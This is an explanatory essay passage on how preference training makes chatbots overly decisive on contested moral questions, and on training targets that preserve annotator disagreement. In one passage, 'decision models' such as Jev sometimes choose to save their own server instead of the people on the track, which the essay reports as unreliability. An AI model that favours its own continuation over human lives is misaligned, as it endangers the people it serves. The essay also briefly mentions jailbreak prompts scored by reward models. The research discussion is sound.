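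If 1,000 people ask the trained chatbot the trolley question, it will tell about 983 of them that the bystander may divert the trolley and 17 that he may not. The loss is larger when the same people are in the minority on many questions. If the 40 raters who chose B vote together on a hundred moral issues and lose each vote by the same margin, the chatbot will express their view about 2% of the time on each one.

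This outcome is defensible. If users resemble the raters, a chatbot that always gives answer A will please 60% of them, while one that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will please only 52% ($0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$). It would also be strange for an adviser to tell one user that an act is permissible and the next that it is forbidden. These arguments support making A the default, but a user who reads A still can't tell that 40% of raters preferred the opposite answer.

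### Reward models and split votes

The calculation assumed that a reward model would give a small gap to a 60–40 item and a much larger one to an item on which everyone agreed. *Diverging Preferences* tests whether real reward models do this, using two datasets of paired chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. The raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs, leaving aside those on which nobody had more than a slight preference. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, and the corresponding figure is 24%.

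They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each dataset with the Bradley-Terry formula, once with majority labels and once with every rater's vote as a separate example. They then recorded the probability the model gave to the answer it scored higher in pairs it had not seen, which would be 0.5 if it couldn't separate the two answers.

| How the raters judged the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
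|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Split | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Split, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the reward models were about as confident when raters had split as when they had agreed. Training on all the votes lowered their confidence on every kind of pair without helping them distinguish agreement from disagreement. Their average confidence was then 0.66 on pairs that had divided the four raters, which is sensible, but 0.67 on pairs where nobody opposed the majority, which is much too low. The HelpSteer2 models did slightly better. Each row is based on 69 to 298 pairs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

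Using all the votes is therefore not enough to produce the calculated gap of 0.405. The reward model also has to predict from the text which answers will divide people, and 10,000 pairs may be too few for it to learn this. However, the second stage would hide most of the effect of its errors. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a chatbot that started at 50–50 would give the favoured answer about 99.9% of the time whether the reward model's figure was 0.663 or 0.669. Even 0.580, the average for pairs that most raters considered a tie, would become 96%.

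### One model and many people

If finished chatbots have gone through something like this, they should give nearly the same answer every time to questions that divide people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking chatbots which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The human answers for comparison came from earlier studies, including *Indecision Modeling* (2020), which showed participants each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents.

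Eight models answered the same 14 questions as the human participants, 60 times each, at a temperature of 1. People went against the majority in 17.3% of their answers. The models departed from their own usual choice less often, in 0.24% to 6.31% of answers, depending on the model. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest rate, with two such answers out of 840.

The models mostly chose the same patient as the human majority when the patients differed only in age or only in drinking. They did not all agree on a question that pairs a non-drinking 32-year-old who has two dependents with a non-drinking 18-year-old who has none. GPT-4o gave the kidney to the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it to the 32-year-old in 97% of its answers, so one of the two must have differed from the human majority almost every time.

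A further experiment with cases that had divided people in earlier research gave a similar result. Where more than 90% of people agreed, the models chose the same patient as they did, but in several of the divisive cases most of the models went against the human majority. The prediction that training will amplify the majority's view is therefore only partly right, since these models were decisive but did not reliably favor the choice of most people in the survey. The raters who helped to train the models may have had other priorities, or the models may have picked up a leaning from their pre-training text.

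The models also tended to make simpler trade-offs than people did. In a comparison of eight patient profiles, people generally gave age more weight than drinking, but might still choose an older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models ranked every young profile above every old one.

Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing 60 answers from one model with the answers of many different people. They argue that one deployed model may answer a great many users, so the spread of its answers should be compared with the spread in the population. That is a good reason to care about the difference between the two spreads, but it doesn't show that each model is more certain than each person. Someone with firm views would also choose the same patient 60 times, and nobody would call that a fault. A population can split 60–40 even if every member is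 sure.

For that reason, the researchers also gave people and models a third option, flipping a coin. People used it across most of the questions. The models rarely did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin almost every time, but much of their output was gibberish.

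Someone may choose a coin flip because they think the patients have equal claims, can't decide, or don't want to be responsible for a death. Hosseini suggests the last reason in an interview with Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article. The rate at which people choose a coin flip therefore doesn't measure how many think the question has no right answer.

### What sampling can and can't reveal

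In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the choices of 19 models with the millions of human decisions from the Moral Machine. They wrote 460 short scenarios about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, translated them into 107 languages, and presented the two groups of potential victims in both orders. For each model, they calculated how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and high-status people over low-status people.

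Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, came within an average of about 24 percentage points of the human figures. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest away, mainly because its figures were close to 0% or 100%. For example, it spared humans over pets in every scenario, whereas people sometimes spared the pets. Llama 3.1 70B came closer to the human proportions on most of the six preferences, but not on gender.

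These results are consistent with sharpening but don't establish it, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, so each model gave only its most probable answer. A model that assigned "save the humans" a probability of 60% in every scenario would have scored 100%, as would one that assigned it 99%. The results therefore show what a user would see at that setting, but not the model's probabilities after training. The researchers also started each model's answer with words to the effect that the car should save one of the groups, because many models otherwise declined to choose.

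Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* by sampling repeatedly at several temperatures. They took 2,000 comments from the Reddit dataset GoEmotions and had four language models label the emotion in each comment 40 times. They then tested whether a model's labels varied more on the comments that had divided the human annotators.

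The models' labels varied slightly more on comments where the human labels varied more. The correlation between human and model variety was between 0.20 and 0.24, where 1 would mean that both ranked the comments in the same order. Each comment had only three to five annotators, so the measure of human variety is rough, and even a perfect model would fall short of 1. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought the models' labels closer to the human distribution, but for GPT-5.4-mini the gap shrank only from 0.575 to 0.554 on a scale from 0 to 1.

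More randomness didn't recover most of the human pattern, so sharpening can't be the whole explanation. This was partly because the models favoured different labels from people. Three of the four chose disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, and chose "neutral" less often. The models were also better at identifying emotions that people express in plain words, such as gratitude, than ones that a reader has to infer, such as realisation. Some of their disagreement with people therefore looks like ordinary error about what a comment means, and more randomness can't add an interpretation that a model hasn't learned.

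### Training on people's own answers

Training with cross-entropy on unaggregated answers should teach a model to reproduce a split in those answers, and two of these studies offer some support for that. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on decisions by 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person for training (3,960 in total) and ten for testing. Before training, none of the models chose to flip a coin. After training on data that included people's coin flips, all four did so in a substantial share of their answers. Their accuracy at predicting individual decisions rose from 41–46% to 56–66%.

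More than 60% of the models' coin flips were on cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Dickerson and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate.

The test is harsher than it appears because each person saw a different set of cases, and the models had to predict one person's response without knowing who it was. Suppose people flip a coin instead of choosing a patient in a quarter of cases, and a model does so equally often but at random. Then 75% of the model's coin flips will fall on cases where the person chose a patient, and it will miss 75% of the people's coin flips, even though its overall rate is right. A small neural network trained only on this dataset predicted 66.6% of the decisions. The best language model, Qwen 3 14B, reached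 65.8%, so it may have been close to the limit of what anyone could predict from the patients' details alone.

A fairer test would show the same case to many people and compare the proportion giving each answer with the model's probability for it. Inoshita and colleagues came closer to this with the emotion labels. They included RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model already fine-tuned on GoEmotions. Its uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.47, about twice the figure for the larger models without such training. Its labels were also closer to the human distribution, with a gap of 0.30 compared with 0.45 to 0.59 for the larger models.

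Much of RoBERTa's advantage came from comments that people agreed on. Its gap on those comments was 0.10, while the other models' gaps ranged from 0.31 to 0.56. Fine-tuning had taught RoBERTa how these annotators use the labels, which helps whether or not they disagree. Inoshita and colleagues still found RoBERTa's largest gaps on the comments people disagreed about most.

Showing a model a few of someone's decisions in a prompt works less well than training on them. Dickerson and colleagues gave eight chatbots 20 decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's other 20. Most improved little or not at all, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 57.2%. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82.4%, so the examples contained enough information to represent an individual's view, but the chatbots used it poorly.

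### When the wording decides

A model that gives the same answer 60 times may still change it when the question is presented differently. In the kidney study, describing patient B before patient A changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in five of the 14 cases. Asking the questions in a different order changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference in up to six. Across the models, almost all these changes occurred in cases where the patients had different numbers of dependents. The order of presentation has no bearing on who should get a kidney, so these reversals don't represent a competing moral view.

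Jin and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models on five paraphrases of each scenario in 14 languages. In about 76% of cases, the model made the same choice for at least four of the five paraphrases; wording had more influence in the rest. Llama 3.1 70B always favoured humans over animals in most languages, but chose the animals more often in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino. Speakers of different languages may disagree about such cases, but machine translation can also change a scenario's meaning.

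Sharpening can amplify effects of this kind. Suppose a new wording changes the raters' votes on the trolley item from 60–40 in favour of A to 60–40 against. The raters' support for A falls by 20 percentage points, but with a penalty weight of 0.1, the chatbot's probability of giving A falls from 98% to 2%.

*Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026) is an unreviewed test of Jev and 13 other "decision models", which return a choice and a probability instead of text. Landes published it on his own website in October. In one scenario, Jev can save five people by diverting the trolley into the server that it runs on. Its three scores for diverting were between 0.67 and 0.72 with one prompt, but between 0.36 and 0.41 with a shorter prompt that mentioned the damage to the server first, so its choice with the second prompt was to let the five people die.

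The shorter prompt changed both the wording and the order of the consequences, and Landes notes that comparing the two prompts can't show which change mattered. He also tried 24 wordings, each in two orders, with 20 people on the track. Jev kept its server in 16 of these 48 versions. Two of the models never kept theirs, and another did in 47.

Few people would find it hard to choose between 20 lives and a server, so these choices are better evidence of unreliability than of moral disagreement. On the standard switch case, 11 of the 13 models other than Jev diverted the trolley in most wordings. But the test does show how a cut-off can turn near-even scores into a firm decision. When the server was on the footbridge, Jev's three scores for pushing it off were 0.55, 0.50 and 0.51. They average 0.52, so a program that acts on any score above 0.5 would push it off.

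### Helpfulness as an alternative explanation

Perhaps models are decisive simply because developers train them to be helpful. People who ask a question usually want an answer, and the kidney prompts included an instruction to select one of the listed options. A chatbot could predict fairly well how people would split between the two patients and still name one, because its training discouraged evasive replies, which users dislike.

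The way developers evaluate chatbots may reinforce the habit. *Diverging Preferences* reports that language models used as judges consistently pick a winner between two answers even when people disagree. These judges therefore give lower scores to chatbots that respond to an unclear request by asking what the user meant. A developer who selects models by these scores will tend to choose ones that commit to one interpretation.

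The coin-flip results don't show which explanation is right. Flipping a coin was one of the permitted answers, so the instructions can't have forced the models to choose a patient. But a model trained to be helpful might have learned that offering to flip a coin is a poor answer to a medical question. Fine-tuning quickly produced coin flips, which suggests that the models could easily express indecision. That fits the idea that they had learned a style of answering, but the change could have been just as quick if they had learned to flip coins from the new examples alone.

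Safety training also often makes models less likely to commit to an answer. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-3 declined to answer 12.1% of their scenarios and that newer models declined far more often, especially on gender. When they altered four open models to suppress refusals, the models' choices became more like people's. This is some evidence that later training affects answers to moral dilemmas, though part of the change may come from counting answers to questions the models had previously refused.

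Helpfulness and sharpening may also work together, because raters judge style as well as substance. If 70% of raters preferred a definite answer to one that presented both sides, the calculation from the start of this section would give odds of $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or nearly 5,000 to 1, in favour of the definite answer. The chatbot would almost never present both sides, even though 30% of raters preferred that.

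Separating the causes would require testing the same model after pre-training, after fine-tuning on written answers, and after training on preferences, using items for which the human proportions are known. If its probabilities were near 60–40 after pre-training and became lopsided only during preference training, and more so under a weaker penalty, that would be strong evidence for sharpening. The tester should also ask the model what share of people would choose each option. If it still answered "about 60%" for option A while always choosing A itself, the training would have changed its responses without removing what it had learned about people's views.

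The kidney, trolley and emotion studies don't make this comparison. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already been chat-trained, so their experiment can't show what made those models decisive. RoBERTa was trained on the emotion labels, but it also differs from the chatbots in size, design and other training data. Most of the models in the kidney and trolley studies are also at least a year old, and developers have since replaced them.

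There is even less evidence on the effect of training models to reason at length before they answer. The kidney study includes one relevant pair of models from the same developer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, departed from its usual choice in 4.4% of its answers, compared with 0.83% for DeepSeek-V3. This is slight evidence against the idea that reasoning training makes a model's answers more uniform. But R1 never chose the coin at the lowest or highest temperature, and one pair of models on 14 questions can't establish a general effect.

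## Training targets that keep the disagreement

A developer can preserve the view of a minority, such as 40 raters in 100, by changing the chatbot's training target. The target can be the proportion of votes for each label, each annotator's own label, or a range of scores instead of a single score. Developers can also handle a disputed item without counting votes, by leaving it out, training the model to decline to answer or to describe the dispute, or writing a rule that sets the answer.

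### Soft labels

Soft labels are the simplest change because they alter only the target, not the loss function. Peterson and colleagues tested them on their 10,000 tiny pictures. They trained eight kinds of image-recognition network twice, once on single labels and once on the share of about 51 people who had chosen each category. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other pictures from the same collection. They raised it from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder set, which required networks to class gazelles as deer, for example.

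Training on soft labels improved the networks' confidence more than their accuracy. Cross-entropy fell by 29% on the ordinary pictures and 38% on the harder ones. The networks trained this way were much less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less so when they were right.

Any softening of the targets might have had this effect, so Peterson and colleagues also tried giving every picture in a category the same averaged soft label. For one network, the loss on people's judgements of new pictures was 0.65 after fine-tuning on single labels, 0.44 with the category averages and 0.35 with the proportions of votes for each picture. Most of the gain therefore came from softening, but using each picture's own votes helped too. Training on single votes sampled from those proportions worked equally well, with a loss of 0.34, as expected from how cross-entropy is calculated.

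The main cost is collecting the votes. Peterson and colleagues paid 2,571 people $1.50 each to classify 200 pictures from a set of 10,000, which comes to about $3,900, or 39 cents for each picture in the set. Votes on moral dilemmas would cost more because the dilemmas take longer to read.

Soft labels record how hard such pictures are to recognise. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) applied the same idea to moral judgements. Its 32,766 stories come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users had cast 626,714 votes, blaming the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or asking for more information. One man's friend thought he had been rude to shut the door on a salesman, but all seven voters blamed the salesman.

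Soft labels helped only a little here. The language model RoBERTa had a loss of 1.043 when trained on majority labels and 1.027 when trained on soft ones. Counting every vote as a separate example gave no improvement (1.045), perhaps because a few stories with thousands of votes dominated the training.

Lourie and colleagues also point out that a model's probability of 50% can mean either an even split among voters or a unanimous vote that is equally likely to go either way. To separate these, they had the model output a positive number for each answer instead of a probability. Outputs of 60 and 40 predict, with fair confidence, a split near 60–40. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same average, but predict a vote that is probably lopsided, in an uncertain direction. Only the first pair would justify telling a user that people disagree. This method matched soft labels on loss.

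### The best score a model could reach

When voters split 60–40 over a story, even a model that predicted the split exactly could match a randomly chosen voter at most 60% of the time, and its expected loss couldn't fall below 0.67. To judge a model's score, a developer needs to know how much of its loss comes from such splits.

Lourie and colleagues estimate the score of an ideal predictor, one that gives the exact share of the whole community that would choose each answer but has no information about which members voted. Treating the recorded proportions as the true shares would make the ideal score look too good. If 80% of a community blames the author, five random voters will all blame the author about a third of the time. The recorded proportion would then be 100% and the best possible loss would appear to be zero, but a predictor that correctly predicted 80% would have a loss of 0.22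 on those votes.

The estimate takes three steps:

1. Find the mix of lopsided and even splits that best explains the votes across the whole dataset.
2. For each item, combine this mix with the item's own votes to get a range of plausible true shares.
3. Work out the ideal predictor's loss for each plausible share, and average.

With $n_j$ votes on item $j$, of which $Y_{j,c}$ are for answer $c$, and an unknown true share $p_{j,c}$, the estimated best loss over $N$ items is

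$$S=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{c}\frac{Y_{j,c}}{n_j}\log p_{j,c}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the plausible shares from step 2. Suppose there are two possible answers and step 1 found every split equally common. An item with five votes out of five for one answer would then contribute 0.17 instead of 0, and an item that split three to two would contribute 0.75 instead of 0.67. In simulations with known true shares, the estimate of the best loss was within about 1%, even with only three votes per item.

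On the stories, the best model's loss was 1.030, and the estimated lowest possible loss was 0.742. Ignoring the stories and always predicting the overall vote shares would give about 1.13 (counting each vote equally), so the model had learned fairly little about what divides people. It did better on a simpler task, choosing the less ethical of two short actions. Its loss there was 0.566, the estimated lowest possible was 0.498, and giving each action a 50% chance would result in 0.693.

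Human performance is a poor substitute for this ceiling. On the stories, people had an F1 score of 0.49, while the best possible score was estimated at 0.71, because one person's answer can't represent a divided community. But the estimate is a ceiling only for predicting votes, including mistaken ones.

### Predicting each annotator

Soft labels don't record who disagreed with whom. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) kept this information by giving a language model a separate final layer for each annotator. The rest of the network is shared and learns from everyone's labels, while each final layer learns only from its own annotator's. The model predicts each annotator's label for a new text, and the developer can count these predictions as votes.

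They tested it on 27,665 social media posts, each labelled as hate speech or not by about three of 18 annotators. The new model predicted the majority labels better than the usual model did, with an F1 score of 59.5 compared with 57.3, even though the usual model was trained directly on those labels. One likely reason is that majority labels can be inconsistent. If two posts contain the same insult but go to different annotators, one may be labelled hateful and the other not, even if each annotator is consistent.

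The extra layers added little training time. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for the usual model and 158 for 18 separate models. Annotators who label few items are a bigger problem. In the GoEmotions dataset, 29 of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 1,000 training comments, and some had no positive examples of a given emotion. The method beat majority training on only two of six emotions. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, though the two methods' scores largely overlapped.

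The spread of the predicted votes also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence. But a simpler model trained only to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, so a developer who only wants to know which items divide people doesn't need to model individuals.

A developer could also model groups of annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and predicts one label per cluster. This reportedly works better than using majority labels or a separate model for each annotator, and takes less training than the separate models.

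Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, went further and trained models to reproduce annotators' reasons as well as their labels. They used VariErr and a similar dataset on whether two questions mean the same thing, each with four annotators. They first checked whether the annotators had recognisable habits. A classifier given one label and its explanation, with the item's content partly removed, identified the VariErr annotator 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Given the average of 50 such pairs, it was right 96.4% of the time.

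Fine-tuning captured these habits better than prompting. A 4-billion-parameter model predicted an annotator's VariErr labels correctly 54.5% of the time when its prompt included 50 examples of that annotator's work and a summary of their habits. Fine-tuning on the annotator's answers raised this to 63.8%. Chen and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the target annotator's explanation over another annotator's for the same label. This made the explanations somewhat more recognisable but left label accuracy about the same, at 62.7%.

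The method needs hundreds of examples and a separate set of fine-tuned weights for each annotator, and it can't yet handle a new annotator who has supplied only a few labels. Much larger models narrowed the gap through prompting alone. Accurately copying a person's judgements raises questions of consent. Chen and colleagues also warn against using such models to infer private characteristics or to replace human judgement where the stakes are high.

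### The 2025 shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a shared task about learning from disagreement. In a shared task, teams compete on the same data, and 15 teams submitted predictions to this one. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and the sentence pairs from VariErr. Teams could predict the proportions of the labels, each annotator's own label, or both.

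The three highest-ranked systems first predicted each annotator's label and then combined these predictions into proportions. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, fine-tuned a language model and put as many of an annotator's past labels as possible into the prompt. These past labels substantially improved its results, while the annotator's age, gender and other characteristics made almost no difference. But another team, which used a smaller model, found nationality and ethnicity useful.

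Predicting individual annotators' labels was much harder when there were many annotators. The irony dataset had 506, and Opt-ICL got 28.9% of their labels wrong. Always predicting the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time, and no other team did significantly better than this baseline. On VariErr, which had four annotators, the best error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the most common label. The leading systems on VariErr also used the annotators' written explanations, which few datasets include.

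Everyone whose labels appeared in the test had also supplied training labels, so the competition didn't measure how well the systems would predict labels from new people. A chatbot developer who wanted to represent the public would need to know this.

### Reward models with a range of scores

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, whoever is judging. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when raters have different preferences, these scores rank answers by their Borda count, given unlimited comparisons between all pairs of answers. An answer's Borda count, a measure taken from a voting system, is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives.

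The Borda count doesn't account for how strongly each rater prefers an answer. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises school pupils on university admission, and most users are from well-off families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a low score, although it matters a great deal to the minority who need it. More comparisons can't fix this, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data.

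Their alternative gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. An answer that some raters love and others hate should get a large $\sigma$.

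On the trolley question, this could change which reply wins. Suppose 100 raters privately score three replies as follows.

| Reply | Score from 60 raters | Score from 40 raters | Average | Borda count | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bystander may divert | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 60% | −1 |
| The bystander may not divert | −1 | 1 | −0.2 | 40% | −1 |
| People disagree, with the main reason on each side | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.1 |

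An ordinary reward model would favour the first reply. A developer who had learned each reply's full range of scores could instead choose the one that describes the disagreement, because it scores better near the bottom of its range.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this cautious rule on Anthropic's dataset of chatbot answers, in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward models were not given labels showing which standard applied. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A version that predicted a range of scores for each reply, and ranked replies by the bottom 1% of their scores, did so for 13.4%. The share of harmless questions for which the more helpful reply ranked higher fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

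When the same model ranked replies by their averages, its result was 32.1%, worse than the ordinary model's, so the improvement came from the cautious rule. The test covered only reward models, not chatbots trained with them. The cautious rule could also give small groups a veto. If 2% of raters firmly believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia and hated being told otherwise, a vague reply could beat the correct one.

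### Leaving items out, declining or describing the dispute

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) avoided ambiguous items when they built the ETHICS dataset of more than 130,000 examples for *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They had several workers relabel each scenario and discarded any with low agreement. For everyday moral judgements, they also avoided asking for scenarios on divisive topics such as mercy killing. The remaining scenarios are meant to be clear-cut under ordinary assumptions. For example, "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

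This makes sense for a test of basic moral knowledge, because a model that approves of an ordinary burglary is plainly wrong. But the filter removes hard questions that have answers along with ambiguous ones, and it keeps anything a like-minded panel agrees on. The annotators all came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. A model trained only on the remaining items will still answer questions about the switch case, and the dataset provides no way to tell whether the model is too confident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024) notes that nobody had studied how well language models' confidence matches people's views on morally ambiguous scenarios.

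A model could also decline to answer, or pass the item to a person, when it predicts that annotators will disagree. In the hate speech experiment, the variance of the predicted votes, which can't exceed 0.25, averaged 0.170 when the model got the majority label wrong and 0.049 when it got the label right. Davani and colleagues suggest sending posts with a high variance to human moderators. This check would miss some of the model's mistakes, because their variance was low.

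A reply that describes the dispute can be informative and accurate, whereas declining to answer gives the user no information about it. A developer could train a chatbot on the reply "In a large online survey, about 81% chose to divert the trolley. Those who object often say that the bystander has no right to kill one person to save others." An annotator can check the survey figure, but there is no established answer for checking a verdict on the bystander.

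This works only after someone has established that the question is contested. A reply that treated Australia's capital as a debate between Sydney and Canberra would mislead people. Even on the switch case, giving each side equal space without the figures would suggest that opinion is evenly split.

### Guidelines that record views and guidelines that impose one

Some disagreements depend on what the developer asked annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive ones, under which they apply a view set out in the guidelines.

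Sixty annotators, randomly divided into three groups of 20, all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
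|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed rules produced the agreement, since asking about criteria without giving those rules had no such effect. Röttger and colleagues infer that people who get only a definition fall back on their own views. They think many existing datasets have this problem, with labels that neither survey people's beliefs properly nor apply one standard consistently.

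Written rules make it possible to identify labelling errors, but high agreement among annotators doesn't mean the rules are right. A social media moderator who misapplies the company's content policy has made a mistake, even if the policy itself is open to dispute. For the switch case, a chatbot developer could write the rule "When every option leads to deaths, recommend the one that leads to the fewest." An annotator who then labelled "do nothing" as correct would have broken the rule.

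Such labels are easier to check if annotators record which part of the guidelines they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that most projects don't do this and proposes that they should.

### What each target would teach about the switch

Suppose 100 annotators judge the switch case and 81 say that the bystander should divert the trolley.

| Training target | What the model learns to give |
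|---|---|
| Majority label | "Divert", with near certainty |
| Soft label | "Divert" with a probability of 81% |
| One label per annotator | A separate prediction for each of the 100 people, of which about 81 should be "divert" |
| A range of reward scores | Widely spread scores for both verdicts, which may favour a reply that more people can accept |
| No label, because the item is left out | Whatever the model carries over from other items |
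| A refusal | No verdict |
| A description of the dispute | A reply that most people would divert, with the main reasons on each side |
| A rule to minimise deaths | "Divert", as an application of the rule |
| A rule never to recommend killing | "Do nothing", as an application of the rule |

Soft labels preserve annotators' disagreement only in the model's probabilities, which someone reading a single answer doesn't see. To show readers the disagreement, the developer has to display the probabilities or train the chatbot on replies that mention it.

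### Errors, panels and single decisions

Soft labels preserve annotators' errors, such as "dog" on the night-time cats, as well as their views. Per-annotator models have the same weakness, and so do the tests that developers use to compare them. The shared task used the labels from VariErr's first round, including those that the annotators who gave them later rejected, so a system could score better by predicting mistakes. The remedy is to remove such errors before calculating the proportions.

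The proportions also depend on who the annotators are. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and in which young adults and people who identified as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. They estimate that representing a population's views on one item takes dozens or hundreds of annotators. One project they mention recruited 641 but could cover only 15 texts. With five annotators, an item on which a population splits 81 to 19 will look unanimous 35% of the time. A soft label from a small or unusual panel is still more informative than the panel's majority vote, but it shouldn't be presented as the public's view.

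Some uses require a single decision, such as whether to remove a post. That decision can be made after training, so it isn't a reason to discard the annotators' votes beforehand. A children's website might hide any post that a model predicts at least 20% of people would find hateful, while an archive for historians might set the threshold at 80%. Both could use the same predictions. Majority labels would lose this information, because a post would be labeled "not hateful" whether 1% or 49% of annotators objected.

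For decisions that must treat similar people alike, a written rule is usually better than predicted votes, because anyone affected can read and challenge it. But Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever chooses the rule can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice.
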